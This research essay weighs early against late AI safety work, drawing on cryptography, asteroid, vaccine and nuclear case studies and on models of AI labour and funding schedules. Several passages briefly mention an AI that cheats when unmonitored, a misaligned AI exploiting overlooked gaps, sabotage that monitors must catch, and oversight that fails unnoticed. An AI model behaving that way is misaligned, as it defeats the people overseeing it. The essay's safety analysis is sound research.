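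Thirty years may turn out to be barely enough. In a talk about the competition, Chen and Moody of NIST said that people would never stop debating whether it was too early to start. They used a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to replace the old encryption and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too soon. Suppose that data must stay secret for ten years, replacement takes ten and the quantum computer is 15 years away. Then attackers can copy anything people send under the old encryption in the last five years of the changeover, and decrypt it with the quantum computer before its ten years of secrecy are up.

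In April 2015, Mosca put the chance of a quantum computer breaking some basic public-key encryption at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. Someone who waited for better-than-even odds would start preparing around 2031. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) notes that it has historically taken 10 to 20 years to go from a standard to full use, which, counting from 2024, would mean 2034 at the earliest. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that US agencies have to protect their most important systems by the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for signatures. NIST says those dates leave "little margin".

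A late, well-funded effort could have hired more cryptographers and engineers, but it would have struggled to make up for the years in which outsiders tried and failed to break each scheme. Those failed attempts are the main reason to trust the schemes that remain. Even four years of them may not be enough, since SIKE survived that long before it was broken.

### Sixty hours against two years

AI may now be able to shorten that part of the process. In 2022, NIST asked for additional signature schemes in case somebody breaks the ones it has chosen. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science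 but wasn't an expert on lattices.

The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but nobody had found a usable one. On HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but the scheme's selling point was its efficiency, so they withdrew it.

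On its face, this is strong evidence for waiting. AI found in a week what human reviewers had missed in two years, and a $100,000 project is easy to repeat on every other candidate.

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, gives a different account in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Two of his colleagues had already made progress towards an attack, and one of them thinks only a modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped. Ducas thinks the last step was easier than finding the right direction. In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography researcher agrees that the attack needed no new mathematics and came from applying known tools more thoroughly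 than anyone had before.

So the model started with a complete public design, published research that had nearly solved the problem, and a small version of the scheme to test its attack on. People had spent years producing these. Nobody has shown how long the model would have taken without them, and it might have been able to produce some of them itself.

The HAWK attack was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. In the same project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack requires far too much computation to run. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

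The timing of the HAWK attack was fortunate too. The designers lost a candidate, but nobody else was harmed because the scheme had not been installed anywhere. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is still choosing and installing new ones. If the competition had started in 2026, people could have used AI to screen the candidates from the first day, but they would probably have had no finished standards to install by 2030.

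### Surveys for asteroids and a test on a harmless one

In 1980, Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers knew what the threat was and how gravity would make it move, but they didn't know whether any large asteroid was heading for Earth.

In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. It met that goal slightly late. Amy Mainzer and colleagues estimated in 2011 that astronomers had found 93% of about 981. None of the known ones is expected to hit Earth in the next century. In 2005, Congress set a second target of finding 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but astronomers fell far short.

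The surveys have therefore helped mainly by showing that the largest part of the risk is much smaller than it might have been, rather than by deflecting anything. Ord gave the value of such information as one reason for doing some research early.

NASA then tested a defence. On 26 September 2022, it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The mission's minimum goal was to change the time each orbit took by 73 seconds. Cristina Thomas and colleagues measured a change of 33 minutes, give or take one minute. Debris thrown out by the impact also pushed the asteroid, and Andrew Cheng and colleagues estimated that the total push was about 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone would have given. Simulations before the test had left that number very uncertain, and it could still be quite different for an asteroid made of something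 else.

A late start is expensive here for a reason that simple arithmetic brings out. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed along its path, the asteroid ends up away from its old position by roughly

distance = 3 × change in speed × time

DART changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same change to a lone asteroid would move it about 256 kilometres for each year of notice. Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, so an asteroid heading for the centre of the planet would need that push about 25 years ahead. With one year's notice, it would need a push 25 times as strong. A government could get some of the extra push by spending more to send a heavier spacecraft or many spacecraft, but it would still need time to build and launch them, and they would need time to reach the asteroid.

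### The coronavirus vaccines

Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process. A vaccine works best if it teaches the immune system to recognise the shape the spike has before this change. After the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, researchers knew that another coronavirus might cause an epidemic, but not which one or when.

The crucial idea partly came from another disease. In 2013, Jason McLellan, Barney Graham and colleagues worked out how to hold a similar protein in its early shape for RSV, a common lung virus. In 2017, Jesper Pallesen and colleagues reported that they had done it for the MERS spike by changing two of its building blocks. The same two changes worked on the virus behind COVID-19. Here is how the first vaccines followed in 2020:

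- 10 January: scientists published the new virus's genome.
- 13 January: Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine.
- 16 March: the first volunteer received it.
- 2 December: Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech that also used the two changes.

The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised 327 days after the virus's genome was published. Moderna designed its vaccine in three days, and almost all the remaining time went to testing and production. Work done after the virus appeared helped a great deal with both. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and Pfizer's main trial enrolled more than 43,000 people. A shorter design stage wouldn't have brought authorisation forward much, because the serial delay had moved to the trials, which have to wait for people to catch the disease.

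It is less clear how much time the early work on the spike saved. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine didn't include the two changes, but Britain authorised it just four weeks after Pfizer's. It was about 70% effective in the first combined results, compared with 95% for Pfizer's, though the trials differed too much for a direct comparison. CureVac's vaccine had both changes but was only 48% effective. It used a lower dose, was tested against newer variants and lacked a chemical modification to its RNA that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had discovered by 2005.

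So the spike design was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but every vaccine in this comparison drew on some earlier preparation. The Oxford team, for example, had already tried its carrier virus in a vaccine against MERS. A team starting in January 2020 without such a platform would have had to develop one before trials could start.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and realised that it might make a bomb possible, though he didn't know which element would sustain it. Uranium fission wasn't discovered until December 1938. Katja Grace, working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied Szilard's efforts, and the institute's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings.

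Szilard's earliest step accomplished little. In 1934, he secretly patented the chain reaction, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon. It is unclear whether he meant to hide the idea, which a patent normally makes public, or to interest the military, but according to MIRI the patent did neither.

His later efforts had more effect. After the discovery of fission, he asked physicists in several countries not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb, and many sensitive results stayed out of the journals. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. Its members thought everyone would soon know the results anyway, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*. The group's 1939 paper on the neutrons that fission releases led several countries to start nuclear programmes.

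Secrecy is a fragile defence because one refusal defeats it. If 20 research groups each have a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all will is only about 36%. An earlier start might have helped Szilard persuade Joliot-Curie, but before 1938 he couldn't have told anyone which experiments to hide.

The best-known success of the secrecy campaign is now in dispute. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In 1940, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite was suitable. The next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite, got a much worse result and had no published figure to compare it with. Germany turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Many accounts credit secrecy with holding the German project back. But *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that Bothe's graphite was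 in fact unsuitable, because it contained more boron than any that Fermi had used, and that the Americans had the advantage of access to exceptionally pure raw material. Had Fermi published, German physicists might still have guessed from his number that purer graphite would work. MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered, since the project fell far behind for other reasons.

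His attempt to raise the alarm also had less effect than people often suppose. The letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee on uranium, but the committee doesn't appear to be why the American project later sped up.

### Asilomar and a danger that did not exist

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying the new combinations could escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In 1974, Paul Berg and colleagues asked other scientists to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them. They agreed to match each experiment's precautions to its estimated danger. For some experiments, they would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

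Grace also studied this case. According to MIRI's other *New report* (2015), she thinks the dangers that prompted the conference were fairly immediate, so the case offers little evidence about preparing decades ahead. The dangers also turned out to be effectively nonexistent. Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time.

The useful results were side effects. Laboratories became safer in general, and the conference plausibly averted regulation and improved relations between scientists and the public. Whether averting regulation was good depends on whether this research needed to be regulated.

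The Asilomar conference was a hurried response, so a late rush could clearly have produced most of what it achieved. Agreement on a pause might have been harder to reach later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds six cases, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar, and suggests that self-governance is more likely when the field is small. By the early 1980s, a pause in genetic engineering would have needed the consent of companies with products to sell.

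### What a wider search found

These five cases are not a random sample. MIRI chose Szilard and Asilomar because people already cited them as successes, and the others are well known partly because the preparations seem to have worked. Carl Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser had earlier listed historical examples of people who acted on predictions ten or more years ahead, and Shulman noted in a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI?* that many of them were likewise known for their prescience or impact.

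This bias makes early preparation look more reliable than it is. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because a hazard that people prevent can look like a false alarm. The encryption competition is more informative than the other cases in that we can count its failures, because NIST kept a list of all the entries.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for less famous cases. Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including how far ahead people acted, how novel the threat was and how little feedback they had while working on a solution. Lead time and lack of feedback carried large weights. Szilard scored 7.24, higher than any of the new cases. Antibiotic resistance came next with 7.11, followed by Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop encryption that resists quantum computers, with 6.80.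 Asilomar scored 5.70. Korzekwa couldn't find enough about a 2006 conference on quantum-resistant encryption to score it.

These scores are rough, and more than half of the cases had an upper estimate above Szilard's score. But the search found no clear example of people working decades ahead on a severe and complex problem without wider scientific concern, similar problems to learn from, or feedback on their progress.

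Some past cases favour waiting. The year 2000 problem, in which old software would misread the date, was easy to fix fairly late. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by Paul Ehrlich, prompted action against a famine that never came on the scale it predicted. Someone who studied only encryption and vaccines would miss the possibility that a threat can be fixed late or turn out smaller than predicted.

The historical cases differed most from AI risk, as people usually describe it, in how much feedback was available. On a scale where 10 means almost no feedback, the cases averaged 3.8 and none scored above 7. Even the people preparing New Orleans for a hurricane could learn from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts suggests that either feedback is so common that AI safety researchers should expect some too, or AI is a rare exception because people have to control a dangerous system on the first try. Current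 models already provide some feedback, as the password-guessing agents did for Anthropic, but they are only weak proxies for future systems.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People prepared best where they knew early what form the threat would take. Shor had written down the attack, astronomers could calculate orbits, and vaccine researchers knew which family the next virus might belong to. By contrast, Szilard's 1934 patent came before anyone knew about fission, and the scientists at Asilomar prepared for a danger that didn't exist. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits Ord's idea of nearsightedness. AI safety researchers know less about their threat than Shor's readers knew about theirs. They can describe some likely failures, such as a model that cheats when there are no signs of monitoring, but they disagree about what a dangerous system will look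 like and which failures will matter most.

People could also test some of the defences safely. NASA chose an asteroid that couldn't hit Earth, vaccine makers ran trials on volunteers, and biologists could check that their weakened bacteria died outside the laboratory. But Szilard had no way to test secrecy in advance, and cryptographers have no large quantum computer to test the new standards against. They can work out what known quantum algorithms would do to a scheme, but they can't rule out an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

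AI safety is closer to cryptography in this respect, because a full test of a safety method would need a system dangerous enough to do harm if the method failed. Unlike asteroid defence, both fields also have to deal with intelligent opponents. A codebreaker looks for whatever the designers overlooked, and a misaligned AI might do the same.

Cryptographers can state exactly what it means to break a scheme, which gives them an advantage over AI safety researchers. Anthropic could therefore leave a model to work on HAWK for 60 hours and then check whether it had succeeded. Many questions about whether an AI system is safe have no equivalent test.

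AI safety also differs from the five cases in who would do the late work. People who leave the research until crunch time will depend on AI systems closely related to the ones they are trying to make safe, whereas NASA's engineers could deflect an asteroid with tools unrelated to the threat. The late help could be far more plentiful than in any of the five cases, but also harder to trust.

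## A simple model of early work and a late surge of AI labour

If AI systems do a great deal of safety research just before the deadline, the work people do now will be a small part of the total. How much this matters depends on how fast extra work loses value as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in his 2015 reply to Ord. He compared an early deadline with a late one and didn't consider AI labour, but AI labour is easy to add to the model.

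### Why each doubling of work may be worth the same

The model is meant for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly. Giving every child a laptop would be hard, but people can estimate the cost. Nobody has a similar estimate for writing down a precise description of human values. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests a rough test for such problems: no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than about a 30% chance of containing the right answer. The essay derives the chance of success as follows:

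1. A problem has a difficulty *D*, the amount of work that solves it. Any less work achieves nothing.
2. *D* lies somewhere between a low figure *x* and a high figure *y*, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it.
3. The chance that *z* units of work are enough is therefore ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm.
4. One more unit of work raises that chance by about 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)), the slope of the curve at *z*.

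Suppose that alignment will take between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, with a 25% chance that the amount needed falls within each of the four factors of ten in that range. The chance of success is then about 17.5% after 5,000 researcher-years and 25% after 10,000, so doubling the work adds 7.5 percentage points, as does going from 500,000 to a million. One extra researcher-year raises the chance by about 1 in 46,000 when the total is 5,000, but only 1 in 460,000 when the total is 50,000.

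The value of an extra year of work depends on the total work people will have done by the deadline, which Cotton-Barratt calls *r*. The extra year changes the outcome only if everyone else's work would have fallen just short, which becomes less likely as *r* grows. Its value is therefore proportional to 1/*r*, even if someone does it when hardly anyone else is working on the problem.

The range of difficulties is a guess, but Cotton-Barratt points out in a companion essay on the value of research that the logarithm reduces the effect of errors in it. If the upper limit were 100 million researcher-years instead of 10 million, an extra year would be worth only a fifth less.

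Errors in the shape of the curve could matter more. If people already know a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 units of work, the chance of success jumps when the total reaches 100,000. Extra work just short of that total is then worth far more than the formula implies. Returns can also fall faster than the formula implies. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers lines of inquiry whose promise varies over many orders of magnitude. If people can tell which are best and try those first, progress approaches a limit, though it may look logarithmic for a long time first.

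Step 1 also describes some safety work poorly, since a method that prevents half of all failures is worth having. When a reader questioned the all-or-nothing assumption, Cotton-Barratt agreed that it isn't always a good one.

### An early deadline against a late one

Cotton-Barratt used logarithmic returns to compare two versions of the AI safety problem. In the first, *S* for soon, people have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years. In the second, *L* for later, they first have to do so 20 to 70 years from now. For either problem *X*:

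- *p*(*X*) is the chance that people will face *X*.
- *m*(*X*) is the chance that one more unit of work on *X* will solve it.
- *v*(*X*) is the expected value of that unit.
- *n*(*X*) is how relevant present work is to *X*, allowing for nearsightedness.
- *r*(*X*) is the total relevant work that people will have done on *X* by the time they need a solution, if *X* is the problem they face.

A unit of work helps only if people face the problem and the work solves it, so *v*(*X*) = *p*(*X*) × *m*(*X*). With logarithmic returns, *m*(*X*) is proportional to *n*(*X*)/*r*(*X*). Dividing the value for *S* by the value for *L* gives

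*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

The ratio leaves out the range of possible difficulties, which could differ between the two problems. The full version includes this range, but Cotton-Barratt thought it would rarely matter much. Even if one problem's range spanned six orders of magnitude and the other's spanned three, the result would change by a factor of two.

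He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio. Their median for the ratio of probabilities was 0.22, which means they thought the late deadline between four and five times as likely. But they thought present work 1.5 times as relevant to the early deadline, and expected the late one to receive ten times as much work in total. The formula gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

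An extra unit of work aimed at the early deadline was therefore worth about three times as much as one aimed at the late deadline, although the early deadline was much less likely. This result depends mainly on the factor of ten. If both problems were going to receive the same amount of work, the ratio would be 0.33, and work on the late deadline would be three times as valuable.

### When early work attracts more work

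This version assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe that, so he made a second model in which work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more.

Suppose that people have done 100 units of work so far and that the total will grow a hundredfold to 10,000 by the deadline. One extra unit now makes the starting figure 101 and the final figure 10,100, so the total is 1% higher whenever the deadline comes. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase always adds the same amount to the chance of success. The value of the extra unit therefore depends on the work done so far, *h*(*X*), and not on the final total:

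*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)]

The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work relevant to the late deadline as to the early one. The formula gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late deadline is now about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. Real growth levels off, so the second model favours the late deadline too much. He thought the results suggested that work for a late deadline is useful mainly when it attracts more people and attention, which agrees with Ord's advice.

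### A handful of estimates

Both results rest on very few opinions, all from one institute:

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 and 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4 and 30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 5 | 3 | 1 and 10 |

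Before giving their estimates, the researchers discussed the probabilities but not the other three ratios. With the lowest estimate for every quantity, the first model gives 0.12, which favours the late deadline by a factor of eight. With the highest estimates, it gives 153, which favours the early deadline. Perhaps nobody gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the answer.

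He therefore concluded only that the two kinds of work are close enough in value for an unusually good project of either kind to beat a typical project of the other. He also planned a larger study to improve the estimates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, the study would measure nearsightedness using old predictions of how people would deal with coming challenges.

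Cotton-Barratt suspected that people were neglecting the early deadline for fear of looking foolish. If the chance of AI arriving soon is 1%, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will almost certainly look foolish afterwards, even if the work was a good bet. However, a large effort that seemed confident of an early date could discredit the field if the date passed without AI arriving.

### The same formula with forecasts from 2026

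By 2026, an early deadline looks far more likely than it did to those eight researchers. The calculations here only illustrate how that affects the first model. They change the probability ratio and keep the other two medians from 2015.

Ord's 2026 forecast implies roughly a 60% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and 23% in the 50 years after that, a ratio of about 2.6. A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) was more cautious. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outdoes top experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person. A median 24 years away puts a little under half the probability within 20 years. If the following 50 years have about the same share, the ratio is roughly 1.

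The 20-year boundary is also less useful now. Cotton-Barratt chose it because he thought the best strategies diverged roughly there, and said that people could move it without changing the formula. A researcher in 2026 may care more about whether she has five years. Ord puts the chance that she won't at one in five, which leaves about 63% for the period between five and 70 years. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.32.

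| Forecast | "Soon" means within | Probability ratio | Value of soon work to later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute researchers, 2015 | 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 20 years | about 1 | 15 |
| Ord, 2026 | 20 years | 2.6 | 39 |
| Ord, 2026 | 5 years | 0.32 | 4.8 |

The panel's date may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This is a reason to shift some probability towards earlier dates, though an 18-month record is weak evidence about whether transformative AI is ten or 30 years away.

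All four results favour the early deadline, but they assume that the late one will receive ten times as much work. That assumption made sense when people did the research, because a longer wait meant more years of labour. If AI does most of the work in a short burst before either deadline, the two amounts of work could be much closer.

### AI labour that adds to human labour

In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2025) described two ways human and AI work might combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, of which people do some and AI does the rest. He gave no equations, so the algebra below is this report's own, and it is one simple way to combine his distinction with logarithmic returns.

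Let *H* be human work and *A* be AI work by the deadline, both in effective researcher-years. One effective researcher-year is the research that one person would do in a year without AI help. In the additive model the total is *H* + *A*, so an extra year of human work is worth

*k* / (*H* + *A*)

where *k* is a constant, equal to 1/ln(*y*/*x*) in the earlier example. Suppose that people do 5,000 researcher-years and AI adds 45,000. (Both figures are invented.) The total is ten times what people would have done alone, so an extra year of human work is worth a tenth as much. If AI adds 495,000, it is worth a hundredth.

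This is the reasoning behind the remark that most safety work done today is marginal, but it assumes that the AI work arrives in time. If there is an even chance that none of it does, an extra human year keeps 55% of its value on average. Putting the average amount of AI work, 22,500, into the formula would give only 18%. Cotton-Barratt similarly argued for using the average of 1/*r* rather than 1 divided by the average of *r*. A small chance that people will have little AI help therefore preserves a good deal of the value of early work.

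The surge could begin quite soon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. AI that can replace engineers may still be poor at other parts of safety research, so this forecast is more relevant to experiments than to conceptual work.

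### AI labour that multiplies human understanding

In Gietelink Oldenziel's multiplicative model, people become research managers for large numbers of AI systems. The bottleneck is their ability to direct the systems and judge the results, so the better they understand the subject, the more they get out of the AI. A standard way to write this is

*R* = *H*ᵃ × *A*ᵇ

where *R* is total research output, *H* now stands for the understanding people have gained from their own research, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that set how much each input matters. Taking logarithms gives

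ln *R* = *a* ln *H* + *b* ln *A*

The chance of success rises with ln *R*, so an extra year of human work is worth

*k* × *a* / *H*

*A* drops out because, with logarithmic returns, two effects of more AI labour cancel exactly. Each bit of human understanding yields more research, but the total amount of research also increases, which makes each unit worth less.

The table compares the two models, using a range of difficulty from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years and setting *a* and *b* to 0.5.

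| | People alone | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with *H* = 5,000 and *A* = 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Chance of success | 17.5% | 42.5% | 29.4% |
| Points added by 100 more human years | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| The same if *A* = 495,000 | 0.22 | 0.0022 | 0.11 |

With 45,000 units of AI labour, early human work is worth five times as much in the multiplicative model as in the additive one, and with 495,000 units it is worth 50 times as much. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that what people learn today will be worth ten times as much in research output at crunch time. This may be true of output, but the chance of success rises more slowly.

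Early human work is worth more in the multiplicative model than in the additive model only if *a* is larger than the human share of all the work, *H*/(*H* + *A*), which is 10% in the example. If AI became so good at directing itself that *a* fell to 0.05, early work would be worth half as much as in the additive model.

The choice of model also affects which deadline to prepare for. Suppose people will do 5,000 researcher-years of work before an early deadline or 50,000 before a late one, and AI will add 45,000 in either case. In the additive model the totals are 50,000 and 95,000, so the late total is 1.9 times the early one instead of 10 times. With Ord's five-year probabilities, the value of early-deadline work falls from 4.8 times that of late-deadline work to about 0.9 times. In the multiplicative model it stays at 4.8 times, because only the human totals count.

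Neither formula can be right for all research. The product would be zero if either input were zero, yet people did safety research for years without AI, and a sufficiently capable AI could presumably do some without people. The additive model seems closer for tasks with a clear test, such as those on which Chen and colleagues' agents beat human researchers. The multiplicative model fits work that somebody has to judge. A reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's essay found language models useful only for questions he could almost answer himself, because a correct answer usually came after several convincing wrong ones. He added that if the models multiply competence, they may make some people's work worse.

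Understanding also has to reach the people who control the AI labour. In a discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a commenter considered a plan to start long research projects now and have AI agents finish them in a few years. The plan works only if the agents take up the project, which may require a decision by the AI company's leaders. A researcher who expects a one in five chance of that should count only a fifth of the benefit, and might do better to spend some of her time making the project easy for others to adopt.

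### Oversight as the limit

In another reply to Gietelink Oldenziel, a commenter agreed that human supervision will limit what people get from AI, but disputed what kind of preparation will help. Someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem at crunch time could research that problem now, so that she can supervise the AI as a professor supervises a graduate student. She could instead work on overseeing AI systems in general, by monitoring their written reasoning and internal activity, restricting what they can do, or having them debate. The commenter expected knowledge of the subject to stop being the bottleneck fairly soon, but expected companies to remain unable to use their most powerful models safely for longer. The commenter also thought better oversight would help with everyone's problem rather than just one.

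The formulas support this reply if oversight research can greatly increase the share of AI labour that is usable. Suppose that a company can safely use only 10% of the 45,000 units, or 4,500, and that better oversight doubles the share. In the additive model, this adds the equivalent of 4,500 researcher-years of human work. In the multiplicative model, with *a* and *b* equal, doubling the usable AI labour is as good as doubling human understanding, which would take another 5,000 researcher-years. If the doubling takes a few hundred researcher-years of oversight work, that work is a much better use of researchers' time in both models.

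Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that anyone could tell whether they had achieved it. To use more AI labour at the same risk, a company has to know the risk, and experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.0001% to 99%. He thought only basic scientific progress, of the kind that subject research provides, could produce trustworthy estimates. The replier answered that the relevant risk is that of one tested model under one plan for using it, and that experts should disagree much less about this. The replier added that a company could also ask whether its safety team is equally worried by two plans. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody can scientifically measure those risks either.

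He is probably right about measurement, and there is no agreed method for calculating a figure such as "10% of AI labour is safe to use". But companies still have to decide how much to rely on their models, and a monitor that catches more sabotage helps them even if they can't calculate the remaining risk. The larger danger is that a monitor that doesn't work makes a safety team less worried. The usable share of AI labour would then appear to double while the risk rose.

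AI may also take over much of the oversight research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that AI systems that do experimental alignment research could do a huge amount to test and improve methods for evaluating other AI research. Early work on those methods would then lose value, just as other work does in the additive model. Early work that people need in order to trust the first AI researchers would keep its value, because those systems can't be relied on to check themselves.

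## Models that schedule effort over time

Cotton-Barratt's ratios help someone decide which deadline to aim an extra unit of work at, but not how to spread many units over many years. Optimal control is the branch of mathematics for choosing such a schedule. It tracks stocks, such as money, trained people or knowledge, that grow or shrink depending on what people do each year, and finds the schedule with the best overall result.

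The ten people who could either do research or together train four new researchers a year are a simple case. If they know the deadline is ten years away, research throughout produces 100 researcher-years and training throughout produces 180. Training for seven years and then doing research for three produces 198. Training in the seventh year adds four people who each work for three years, or 12 researcher-years, which is more than the ten they would produce by doing research. Training in the eighth year would add only eight, so they should switch to research after the seventh.

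Nobody knows the real deadline. The models that include one therefore rate each path by its average result over a forecast of possible dates.

### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over whoever is building AGI, and saves the rest. With most of their default values filled in, the three stocks change like this:

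- Money: yearly change in *M* = *r* × *M* − *x* − *y*, where *x* is spending on research, *y* is spending on influence and *r* is the growth rate of savings, which starts at 20% and falls towards 8.5%.
- Research: yearly change in *R* = *x*⁰·³ − 0.03 × *R*.
- Influence: yearly change in *I* = *c* × *y*⁰·² × *I*⁰·³ − 0.25 × *I*, where *c* falls as more groups compete for AI developers' attention.

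Influence fades much faster than research, losing half its value in under three years. It also gets more expensive. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness (*S*), in which more of one partly makes up for a shortage of the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance that it goes well is

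1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l* × (*S* − *S*₀)))

This S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, steeply around the halfway point *S*₀, and slowly again near the top. The number *l* sets the steepness. In the "easy" case, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is 25%, and about 5.5 more units of preparedness would raise it to 50%. In the "hard" case, the chance starts at 4%, and reaching 50% takes about 64 more units. An extra unit in the hard case raises the chance about 6.5 times as much at the halfway point as at the start.

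The best path gives these average yearly rates of spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money:

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The ranges cover slightly different figures in different parts of the essay. Research and influence each get roughly half. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% a year, should spend at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%. Ord's 2026 median is 12 years away, between the medians in the first two columns, which were 8 and 18 years away in 2022.

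The hard row has both the fastest and the slowest spending. If AGI is probably decades away, a funder at the flat bottom of the curve can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part. If AGI is probably eight years away, the savings won't have time to grow, so saving gains little.

Getting the schedule right often matters less than one might expect from the gap between 3% and 35%. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raises the discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by only 1.6% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These are relative gains, so a 39% improvement would turn a 20% chance into about 28%.

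The model's inputs, of which there are around 40, are also uncertain. Cook, who supplied the estimates, wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he later drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. More than half of the wealth behind the original estimate of available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. In this model, a smaller fund should spend more slowly because it has to save for longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

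### The parameters for haste and nearsightedness

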